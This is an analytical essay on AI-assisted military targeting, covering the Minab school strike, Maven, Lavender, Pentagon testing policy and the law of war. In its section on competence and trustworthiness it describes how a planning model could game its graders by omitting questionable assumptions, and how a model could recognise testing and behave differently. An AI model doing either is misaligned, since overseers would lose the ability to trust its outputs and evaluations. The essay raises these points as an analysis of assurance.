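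American records still listed the school as a military building. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets. Each entry has an agency responsible for updating it, which for the school was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. The DIA's entry reached Central Command with a code that marked the school as a military target, and officers there used the data to create the strike coordinates.

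In 2019 at least one analyst flagged the change in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. The military's images of the site were reportedly seven years old, but images from 2019 should already have shown the play area.

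Other checks could have caught the mistake. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command skipped it.

The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked in the office that updated them, told the Associated Press that the updates stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer).

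In July, CNN cited three unnamed sources as saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts prompting users to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) adds that, according to two of the sources, commanders did not want to hold up the target lists. Central Command did not respond to The New Arab's request for comment.

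News of the bombing in Tehran had reached the school that morning, and teachers were phoning parents to collect their children when at least two missiles struck. Death tolls differ partly because the explosions made many bodies unrecognisable. In March, Iranian officials reported at least 175 deaths, while Amnesty International (2026) reported 168. In April the county prosecutor reduced the official toll from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm, gives a range of 157 to 168 deaths, including at least 123 children, all aged 13 or under.

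A preliminary American inquiry found within two weeks that the United States was responsible, according to officials who spoke to The New York Times. Cooper then ordered a fuller investigation by an organisation outside his command. Its findings reached Central Command in April, but an official quoted by Egypt Independent said failures going back years needed further examination. In May, Cooper told Congress that the incident "correlated" with an American strike, without accepting responsibility. President Trump said in the summer that he didn't think the United States had done it.

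The Pentagon had still not published its report on the Minab strike by 23 October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described AI's role as unresolved. A UN mission had already counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In 2021, by contrast, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details after one of its missiles killed ten civilians in Kabul.

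### Whether the software was at fault

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the deadly school strike, and that it probably resulted from a common human error in wartime. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign also blamed humans, specifically the people who had built the target lists.

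Later reports are less favourable to the software. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), Bloomberg reported in September that Pentagon investigators had identified outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. EconoTimes adds that Bloomberg reported Maven had recommended the site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale intelligence about Minab and that it didn't, but the article comes from a partisan newsletter and its headline claims more than its evidence supports. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

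Palantir and the investigators could both be right. A program has not malfunctioned if it recommends attacking a site that its records list as a naval facility. But if people checked old records less carefully because they expected the program to catch outdated ones, relying on it still made the mistake more likely. Similarly, breast-screening readers missed more of the cancers that AI had failed to mark. For Minab, however, the evidence is a second-hand report of what unnamed staff expected.

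It is also hard to reconcile with CNN's account, in which alerts about old intelligence existed and people bypassed them. Perhaps the alerts belonged to a different program from Maven, or so many old records carried the same alert that staff began ignoring it. The unpublished report could presumably settle this. The answer matters because a missing alert needs a different remedy from an ignored one.

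Armed forces can make this mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. Lawfare argues that the problem in Minab was also a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not that process used AI.

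This is probably right about the cause, but it leaves out the effect of scale. Suppose one target record in 1,000 describes a civilian building as military. A headquarters that strikes 50 targets a day would hit such a building about once every 20 days. At 1,000 targets a day, it would hit about one a day unless it also did more checking. Defense One (2026) concludes from Minab that Maven lets the process move faster than people can validate its steps.

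The error rate in Iran is unknown. Cooper told Congress that his staff had examined 39 incidents listed by The New York Times and that only Minab matched an American strike. If Minab was the only wrong target in 13,000 strikes, the error rate was below 0.01%, which would be very low. But Central Command was assessing its own strikes, and critics pointed to other damaged civilian sites.

Extra reviewers who opened the same database entry would not have helped, as with the clinic that an old entry labels as a command post. A current satellite image or a search for the building's address would probably have revealed the school, and 29 minutes is plenty of time for either, so a lack of time per target doesn't fully explain the failure. Somebody also needed a reason to look beyond the database, and if CNN's sources are right, the alerts should have provided one.

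Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command has also added more public information to the process and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets.

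These changes seem well chosen because they give reviewers evidence from outside the old record. But Maven cannot correct the official database, so an error it flags could remain there and reach another headquarters. Staff may also come to rely too heavily on the new flags.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel had used AI to produce large numbers of targets before the Iran war. Its Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures, while Lavender, which +972 Magazine described in 2024, rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that AI produced 100 targets a day in Gaza during the 2021 war, compared with about 50 a year from analysts previously. The military said it struck more than 12,000 targets in the first 27 days of the Gaza war that began in October 2023, or about 444 a day. That daily rate is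 higher than the American average in Iran, although Gaza is thousands of times smaller.

The dispute about review time concerns Lavender, whose targets officers reportedly reviewed for about 20 seconds each. One officer said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to +972's sources, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, and officers often checked only that the target was a man. At 20 seconds per target, one officer could approve the whole list in about 26 eight-hour days.

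The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants. It says its systems are tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions and the military's own rules. Some officers could have ignored this requirement, so the denial does not quite contradict the officers' accounts. Records of when reviewers opened and approved each file could settle whether they followed it, but neither side has published any.

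Lavender's reported accuracy makes the length of the review especially important. +972's sources said that a manual check of several hundred cases had found it right about 90% of the time. If a wrong strike is 50 times as bad as a missed valid one, the invented figure used earlier, a reviewer who blocks 5% of valid targets would have to stop about 83% of the wrong ones before using the list did less harm than discarding it. It seems very unlikely that anyone could do this in 20 seconds.

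Errors like the one in Minab should be easier to catch than Lavender's, because overhead images can show a playground but not whether someone belongs to an armed group. The time a review needs therefore depends on the kind of target, and an average such as 29 minutes could be more than enough for a building but far too short for a person.

### Who sets the pace

Hill and Gerras, the Army War College professors who think AI will eventually surpass the best officers, argued in *War Room* in December 2024 that human control will fail at this speed even if human judgement is excellent. They expect sensors and autonomous weapons to require decisions faster than people can make them. Each delay would leave the next decision based on older information, and officers under pressure would look for shortcuts.

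Hill and Gerras expect some officers to approve recommendations in bundles and others to defer to the software. A third group might change the software's settings without permission, for instance to let it handle more decisions by itself. These shortcuts formally keep a human in the loop but maintain at best "an illusion of human control". Hill and Gerras compare the officers to Lucille Ball's character in a television comedy, who stuffs chocolates into her clothes because the conveyor belt moves too fast for her to wrap them. They conclude that weapons able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable.

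The Iran campaign partly supports their prediction. A commander with 86 seconds per target has to approve targets in batches, and bypassing alerts to keep a list on schedule is the kind of shortcut they predicted.

But their argument depends on officers having little control over timing, and American commanders had a good deal of it in the Iran campaign. The United States chose the day the war began, and many of its targets were buildings, which could not move. According to CNN's sources, commanders could have waited for the checks and decided not to. If so, the illusion of control in Minab came from a decision about pace that people could have made differently.

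The Post's sources said that the faster pace reduced Iran's ability to strike back, and a missile launcher left alone for an hour may fire or move. This is a strong reason to strike launchers quickly, but a weaker reason to rush a strike on a naval compound in Minab, unless something there posed an immediate threat. A headquarters can strike the launchers first and delay strikes on fixed sites near homes and schools until someone has looked at a recent image. Spreading 1,000 targets over three days would give the 20 reviewers 86 minutes for each.

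The time that software saves could also be used to check targets. If it cut the work of preparing each target by two hours, using a quarter of that time for verification would add half an hour of checking per target. Cooper presented the time saved as a way for leaders to make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react", and the campaign seems to have used much of it to strike more targets sooner.

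Slower or better-staffed review would still need trained people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, has said that targeting declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people for the jobs. Keeping 208 reviewers on duty at all hours would take more than 600 people in three shifts, and training that many could take years. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, Central Command's team for limiting civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Commanders in February 2026 could not have fixed these shortages before the first strikes, but they could have struck fewer targets.

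Against a stronger enemy, armed forces might not have the option of slowing down. Hill and Gerras write about high-intensity war, in which the other side also has masses of drones and missiles and partly sets the pace. A fleet under missile attack cannot spread its decisions over three days. The Iran campaign is therefore a poor test of their prediction for a war with China. It is a much better test of whether armed forces slow down when they can, and the evidence on that so far is discouraging.

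## Testing and monitoring systems before and during use

An officer with 86 seconds per target cannot reliably pick out one bad recommendation among hundreds of good ones, so most of the confidence in a target list has to come from evidence about the system that produced it. Engineers use the term "assurance" for the evidence and procedures that justify relying on a system for a given use. Testing supplies much of that evidence, but it proves less than people often assume.

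### What a clean test record proves

Suppose experts mark a system's answers to n test cases and find no grave errors, such as a school labelled as a barracks. Let e be the true rate of grave errors. If the cases are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of e at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3/n

(The 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20.) If the error rate were higher than this, the experts would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one error. Showing that a system makes fewer than one grave error per 1,000 decisions therefore takes about 3,000 cases with no grave errors, or 30 days at 100 expert-marked cases a day.

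| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Days at 100 cases a day | Grave errors in 13,000 strikes at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 | 130 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 | 13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 | 1.3 |

The last column uses the number of American strikes in the Iran campaign. Even a limit of one grave error per 1,000 strikes would allow 13 in a campaign of that size. Small tests are weak evidence that a system is reliable. If the Air Force graded only 29 plans from the best DASH-3 tool, even a perfect score would have been consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

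Good systems are also likely to fail this test. A system that errs once in 2,000 decisions has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. After one error, the experts need about 4,700 cases in total to support the same claim. Fixing that error may change how the system handles the other 2,999 cases, so those results may no longer hold, though the developers will be tempted to count them as a pass.

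Marking 100 cases a day at half an hour each takes 50 hours of expert time, drawn from the same small pool of people who could be reviewing real targets. Markers also make mistakes. If they miss half of the grave errors, finding none in 3,000 cases rules out only grave-error rates above two per 1,000.

### How war breaks the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble the cases the system will meet in use. Both assumptions are doubtful even in peacetime, because designers tend to write a few scenarios and vary the details. Suppose they make 3,000 cases out of ten crises, and the system gets either every version of a crisis right or every version wrong. The 3,000 cases then provide about as much information as ten, and a test with no errors rules out only error rates above 26%.

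In war, an enemy also chooses many of the cases the software faces. During the 1999 Kosovo war, Yugoslav forces put out dummy tanks, and NATO aircraft bombed some of them. If an enemy discovers that a certain tarpaulin makes the software classify a missile launcher as a lorry, it will put that tarpaulin on every launcher. A mistake that occurred once in 3,000 test cases will then occur every time. Armed forces can prepare by paying a "red team" to try to fool the system. The time and skill the team needed to find a trick that worked would be a more useful measure than an error rate, which this kind of test does not produce.

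Outdated data can corrupt the test as well as the system. American records listed the school in Minab as a military building. If experts had graded a test against those records, they would have marked as correct a recommendation to strike the school. The correct answers in a test, like a reviewer's evidence, need to come from sources the system doesn't use.

Errors also repeat across every unit that uses the same model. Suppose a ruse has a 5% chance of fooling any one of 20 headquarters. If each relies on its own analysts, the enemy can expect to fool one on average and has practically no chance of fooling them all. If all 20 use one model, the average number fooled is the same, but there is a 5% chance that the ruse works everywhere at once. Asking a second headquarters to check the first would not help. But when a model is shared, one repair fixes every copy.

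Using several models should reduce this risk. In May 2026, according to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon increased the number of companies authorised to supply frontier AI for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. But models that learned from similar text and read the same target database could easily make the same mistakes.

Finally, armed forces keep replacing the models. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. Whatever Central Command learned about Claude's mistakes in Iran is only weak evidence about the mistakes a successor would make. Testers can reuse old cases on a new model as long as its developers haven't seen them, and this takes much less work than writing new ones. But Kane and Chaudhry are right that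 "test now, deploy forever" cannot work for software that changes so often.

### Decisions on which experts disagree

Testers can count a system's errors only if there is a right answer, and experts don't agree on one for some military decisions. In 2022 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, announced In the Moment, a programme for such decisions. DARPA (2022) pointed out that two experienced leaders may decide differently in the same situation, so the programme measures how closely an algorithm's choices match those of a trusted person. Turek (2024), of DARPA, defines trust in the algorithm as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to it.

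The researchers began with battlefield triage, in which a medic with too little time and equipment decides whom to treat first. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes an early set of scenarios whose possible answers reflect a high or low level of some attribute, such as risk aversion. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), the casualties include a thief and someone who tried to stop the thief. When the researchers set an AI system to value "moral desert" highly, it treated the second person first.

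An experiment has three stages. In the first, participants work through scenarios that reveal their priorities. In one scenario from *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025), they see two casualties and choose among five courses of action, some of which favour the patient more likely to survive and others the patient in worse condition. The researchers turn these answers into a profile and store it as a probability distribution, because people don't choose the same way every time.

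They then configure an algorithm to match a profile. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by one of the contractors, describes how a language model rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute, and a simple formula picks the option closest to the profile. Finally, participants see the decisions of several anonymous decision-makers, without knowing that any of them is a machine, and report how much they trust each one and whether they would delegate to it.

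Cohn and colleagues at first found no significant link between alignment and trust among 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics. They had asked roughly 12 questions per attribute, although their own preliminary analysis suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50. After revising the scenarios, they found a link for the priority people gave to saving the most lives, but not for the priority they gave to patients' later quality of life. They found a link for both after changing the scoring method. Choosing a new method after seeing a disappointing result makes a chance finding more likely, so the quality-of-life link needs to be tested in a new experiment.

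A larger set of results, from McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, is more encouraging. It covers 64 military medical staff, most of them probably combat medics, and four attributes:

- how far they favour patients who were not to blame for the incident
- how far they favour members of their own unit
- how far they put their own safety first
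- whether they search for more casualties or stay with the ones they have

Participants who had to choose between an algorithm set to match them and a baseline version picked the matched one 85% of the time. According to Kitware, that is the target for the programme's second phase, up from 60%.

But people had to choose one of the two algorithms, so the 85% shows only which one they preferred, not whether they would hand real patients over to it. Alignment and trust were weakly correlated, at about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in medics' trust in a decision-maker.

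British researchers repeated the approach with military medics in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published by the defence ministry's laboratory, Dstl, gives no results.

People may also trust an algorithm because it shares their faults. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which the wounded are treated. An algorithm that copied a medic who puts comrades first could break that rule, and the medic would be more willing to delegate to it. The British scenarios avoid the worst of this problem by making the injuries comparable. Somebody has to decide which priorities are acceptable before anyone builds them into software.

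The method could still be useful for targeting. The earlier figure of 50, for how much worse a wrong strike is than failing to strike a valid target, was invented. Testing with scenarios like these before a war could show what figure a commander's choices imply, and whether a program's choices imply a similar one.

The second phase of In the Moment, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cyber security and to decisions that an AI system makes without human supervision. In cyber defence, there may be no time to consult a human. But the evidence so far comes from short triage exercises, so it provides little support for removing human supervision in a different field.

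### Competence and trustworthiness

In these experiments, researchers chose the priorities and checked that the algorithm applied them. A more capable model might interpret its instructions correctly and still pursue a different goal. For example, developers might train a planning model to make good plans by rewarding those that graders approve. The model could instead learn to make plans that look good to graders, perhaps by leaving out assumptions they would question. Graders would rate both kinds of plan highly until the missing assumptions affected the results.

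Memorandum 11, the national security directive that President Trump signed in June 2026, defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. Steerability is defined as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it.

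The 3,000 clean cases are evidence of reliability but much weaker evidence of steerability, because a model that pursues the wrong objective may give the right answer whenever the intended objective would lead to the same answer. A capable model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, in which case more test cases of the same kind would add little. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December, that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

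An imperfectly aligned model can still be useful. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) separates an agent's accuracy from how well its values match those of the person delegating to it. Trusting an agent with every kind of problem requires nearly perfect alignment, but delegating in one particular context can be sensible despite serious misalignment if the agent's better accuracy or wider reach makes up for it.

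A model that identifies radar emitters better than analysts do might thus be worth using for that task alone, where its output is narrow and other sensors can check it. The argument is much weaker for an agent that chooses the targets, writes the orders and reports on the results, because a good record on any single task justifies less trust in an agent as its job widens. The Pentagon's current Agent Network project is meant to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

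### The American rules and the case for speed

Since January 2026, the Pentagon has aimed to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, set this target and made speed of delivery a "primary procurement criterion". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

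The 3,000-case test would take all 30 days, even if the experts had the cases ready on the morning of the release and found nothing wrong. Any repairs or red-team testing would make the model miss the deadline.

Hegseth's argument should be taken seriously, because delay can also kill people. Suppose the model in service makes two grave errors per 1,000 strikes and its replacement would make one. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, 342 strikes a day, waiting 30 days would lead to about ten more grave errors. An enemy that adopts better models sooner could also kill soldiers whom a faster programme would have saved. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the policy but write that the barriers the Pentagon removed were "long overdue for removal". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as calling barriers such as those to testing "operational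 risks". A test that takes a year is a bad one if the model it assesses will be obsolete in six months.

This argument assumes the new model is better at the task, but nobody knows that until somebody tests it. Newer models are usually more capable in general, but one could still be worse at reading a particular kind of radar image. Armed forces can find out without much delay by running both models on live cases while showing staff only the old one's answers. If the two disagree on 5% of 10,000 recommendations, experts need to mark only those 500 to learn which model does better. This would not reveal mistakes that both models make.

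Kane and Chaudhry add that skipping evaluation may be self-defeating, since operators will learn to distrust and work around a model whose failures nobody has identified. They also report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. Waiving requirements evidently hasn't been enough to speed up those projects.

In practice, the Pentagon still tests AI systems before use. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported the planned launch on the department's generative AI platform. ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). It was approved only for unclassified work. Security testing mainly concerns whether outsiders can break in or extract data, so a model that passes can still recommend the wrong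 building as a target.

Memorandum 11 emphasises testing more than the January strategy did. It makes assurance one of four pillars of policy and calls for "rigorous" testing, though it also orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It requires the defence secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard test methods for review within 120 days, by 3 October. The methods may remain classified. The memorandum also calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. It requires contracts or other means to stop suppliers from materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval. An unannounced update could make earlier test results worthless.

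Kane and Chaudhry criticize the memorandum for naming no office responsible for assurance and directing no money to it. This is a little too harsh, since the memorandum does assign the test methods, but nobody has the job of deciding that a system has failed. They also attribute the one-month deployment rule to the memorandum, but its public text contains no such rule. The 30-day target comes from the January strategy.

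Congress has imposed a slower process by law, so the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive it. Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI legislation) requires a team under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to write a standard framework for assessing models. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, documentation, security and ethical principles, and it must set periods for validating models. It must be ready by 1 June 2027, and the Pentagon must finish assessing its major AI systems by 1 January 2028.

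The law's timetable does not match the 30-day target. A model that entered service in January 2026 could operate for nearly two years before the law required anyone to assess it, and the Pentagon would probably have replaced it several times by then. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, make a similar point about the pace of model releases. They also object that Congress left terms such as "governance structures" undefined and set no minimum performance, although they accept that standards fixed in law could soon be outdated.

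Their most important criticism is of the definition of a major system, which requires at least 500 users in the department each year. Some of the most powerful tools may have far fewer. AI makes this worse because it reduces the number of people needed for a task, and a system used by targeting teams of 20 people would need 25 such teams to reach the threshold. It would be better to decide which systems need assessment by counting the decisions a system influences, or the people those decisions could kill.

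Section 1533 does point towards a sensible compromise, because it requires the team to match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. A model that drafts routine letters could reasonably go into service within 30 days, after a few hundred test cases. For target recommendations, a deadline counted from a product's launch has little to do with how long it takes to find the errors.

### Watching a system in use

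Testing has to continue after deployment because conditions change. A headquarters could have experts check 100 randomly chosen recommendations a day against independent evidence. If the system made one grave error per 1,000 recommendations, they would find one about every ten days. If the enemy found a way to deceive the system and the rate rose to one in 100, they would find about one a day, and the change would be easy to notice within a week.

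In a campaign as fast as the one in Iran, however, a system could make many grave errors within a week. With 1,000 recommendations a day, a 1% rate of grave errors would mean ten on the first day, and a sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect that a system has deteriorated, but it does little to protect the people affected first. It works best alongside a rule that targets near homes and schools always get a fuller check.

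Suppliers may notice problems that a headquarters can't see, such as the same model misbehaving for another customer. In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would require large AI contractors to report such problems to the Pentagon. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model after discovering that it was material. The Iran campaign averaged about 2,400 strikes every seven days, so a shorter limit would make sense for models that help to choose targets.

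A warning is useful only if the commander can act on it. Memorandum 11 defines a controllable system as one that people can correct as well as monitor. The surest correction is to stop using the system, but a corps that has cut most of its targeting staff can't return to its old method mid-war. Its commander would have to choose between striking far fewer targets and continuing to use software known to be faulty. Keeping an older model ready, and enough trained people to run a slower process, would make it easier to switch off the faulty software.

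## Legal responsibility for decisions that follow AI advice

A commander who keeps using a targeting system after learning that it is faulty takes a legal risk as well as a military one. Under the law of war, an attack must meet the same tests whether a sergeant or a language model recommended it. It is hard to say what those tests require of an officer who can't see how the model reached its recommendation.

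### The law of attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). The United States has not ratified it, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that the provisions on choosing and verifying targets are also customary law, which binds even states that have not ratified the treaty. Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may target only military objectives, which are those that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A barracks that has become a school no longer qualifies. If there is doubt about a building that normally has a civilian use, the attacker must presume it is civilian.

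The rule on precautions requires militaries to do everything feasible to verify a target and to take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout planning and execution. The proportionality rule, which bans excessive civilian harm, offers little protection when verification fails. If software labels a school as an empty depot, it will estimate close to zero civilian deaths, and the strike will pass the proportionality test because of that error.

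Courts judge an attacker by the information available at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him, and the judges assessed his decision by how the situation had looked to him then. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia added a standard of care when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. The tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Under this test, ignoring available information does not protect an officer from liability.

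A state is legally responsible for everything its armed forces do, even if no guilty individual has been identified. The Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States ratified, makes a state liable to pay compensation when its forces break the convention's rules. Governments often pay without admitting that they broke any rules. In 1996, for example, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655 without accepting legal liability.

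Individual guilt is much harder to establish. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who sincerely mistook a school for a barracks has therefore not committed the crime of intentionally attacking civilians, however careless the mistake. (The United States has not joined the court, though most of its allies have.) The judges in the Galić case also accepted recklessness, but not negligence. Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It doesn't cover honest mistakes either, because it applies only when subordinates have committed a crime.

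Armed forces mostly deal with mistakes through discipline. In 2015 an American gunship crew mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban-held building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people and charged none of them with a crime. One argument for this leniency is that officers who expect prison for an error will hide it. But it also means that someone whose serious carelessness kills dozens of people may receive only a letter of reprimand.

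### Two commanders and one system

Suppose two commanders use the same AI system to classify buildings as military or civilian, and each kind of classification has proved right 97% of the time. The system classifies a building in a town as a weapons store, and the first commander approves a strike on it, but the building is a school. The second commander overrides the system when it classifies a farmhouse as civilian, because he trusts an informant who says a rocket crew is inside, and the strike kills a family.

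The commander who hit the school would cite the system's 97% accuracy, but that figure is an average across different kinds of target. For example, if 900 of the last 1,000 verdicts concerned radars and launchers in open country, 9 of those might have been wrong, while 21 of the 100 verdicts on buildings in towns were wrong. The system would then be right 97% of the time overall, but only 79% of the time for buildings in towns. A one-in-five chance of error leaves real doubt, so the presumption of civilian use would arguably apply.

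This commander should therefore have asked how well the system performs on targets of this kind and how old the underlying intelligence was, and should have obtained at least one piece of evidence that had not passed through the system. If a recent image takes ten minutes to get and the building will still be there, getting the image is feasible, and skipping it is hard to defend even if the system is very accurate. If the developers had disclosed only the system's overall accuracy, much of the fault would be theirs.

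If the commander did all this and the image showed nothing unusual, the strike would probably satisfy the American reading of distinction, which Just Security explains requires only a reasonable belief held in good faith. On a stricter reading, the rule concerns what the building actually is, so the state would have broken the law even though nobody was to blame.

The commander who hit the farmhouse needed much stronger evidence. Before the informant's report, the odds were 97 to 3 that the building was civilian. If the informant reports fighters in 80% of the cases where they are present and in 5% of those where they are not, the report multiplies the odds of a military target by 16, bringing them to 48 to 97, or about one chance in three. Live video of rockets leaving the yard might have justified the strike, but one informant's report did not. Disagreeing with an accurate machine is not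 negligent in itself, since the law expects people to use their judgement, but a commander who overrides it to attack should have relevant information that the machine lacked.

A commander can also override the system by holding fire. If the system correctly identifies a rocket launcher, the commander refuses to strike, and the launcher then kills civilians in a nearby town, the law of attack barely applies, because the commander made no attack. The commander might be disciplined for failing in a duty, but is very unlikely to face a war crimes charge. The law thus treats a wrong strike as much worse than a failure to strike, much as the invented factor of 50 did.

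If the system were right 99.9% of the time, a commander with ninety seconds to decide could more easily defend relying on it. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes 167 hours of staff time, and a headquarters could reasonably spend those hours on the 100 most doubtful targets. Overriding the system's verdict that a target was civilian would become much harder to justify, since the same informant's report would leave only about a 1.6% chance that the farmhouse was military. What counts as reasonable therefore changes as machines improve. But a court should ask what the commander had grounds to believe about the system, and supporting a claim of 99.9% accuracy takes about 3,000 test cases without an error.

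### Whether a state must use the better machine

If it can be unreasonable to ignore an accurate system, it may also be unlawful not to use it at all. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods of attack. A headquarters that has a tool proven to halve its wrong strikes, and has time to run it, would be neglecting a feasible precaution if it didn't use it. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) notes that people increasingly see AI targeting tools as a way to meet the duties of distinction and proportionality, although the article is mostly about the tools' dangers.

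Civilian negligence law offers a parallel. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios and so missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the judges thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a cheap and obvious precaution.

The argument is fairly convincing for a commander who already has the tool, but weaker as a case for requiring states to buy one. The same question arose over precision-guided bombs, and states have generally not accepted that they must acquire them or use them exclusively. "Feasible" means practicable given both military and humanitarian considerations, so the standard would excuse a brigade that had lost its data link or an army that could not afford the system.

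A system that makes fewer errors can also kill more civilians. Suppose, again with invented figures, that analysts get 40 targets in 1,000 wrong and kill two civilians with each mistake. Software gets only 20 wrong but kills five civilians each time, because its errors tend to hit crowded buildings. It makes half as many mistakes but kills 100 civilians instead of 80. Wrong strikes can also increase if the number of targets grows faster than the error rate falls. A headquarters that cuts its error rate from 2% to 1% while going from 50 targets a day to 1,000 goes from one wrong strike a day to ten. The law mostly applies to attacks one at a time, so each strike could look better than before even though more of them are wrong. No armed force appears to have published the error rates needed to show whether any system avoids these problems.

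Proportionality judgements are harder still to hand over to software, because even a perfect forecast of civilian deaths doesn't determine whether they are excessive relative to the military advantage. In 2000, a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing campaign thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same relative weight to military advantage and civilian injury. A duty to use better software could therefore cover the estimate of deaths, but a person would still have to decide whether that number is excessive.

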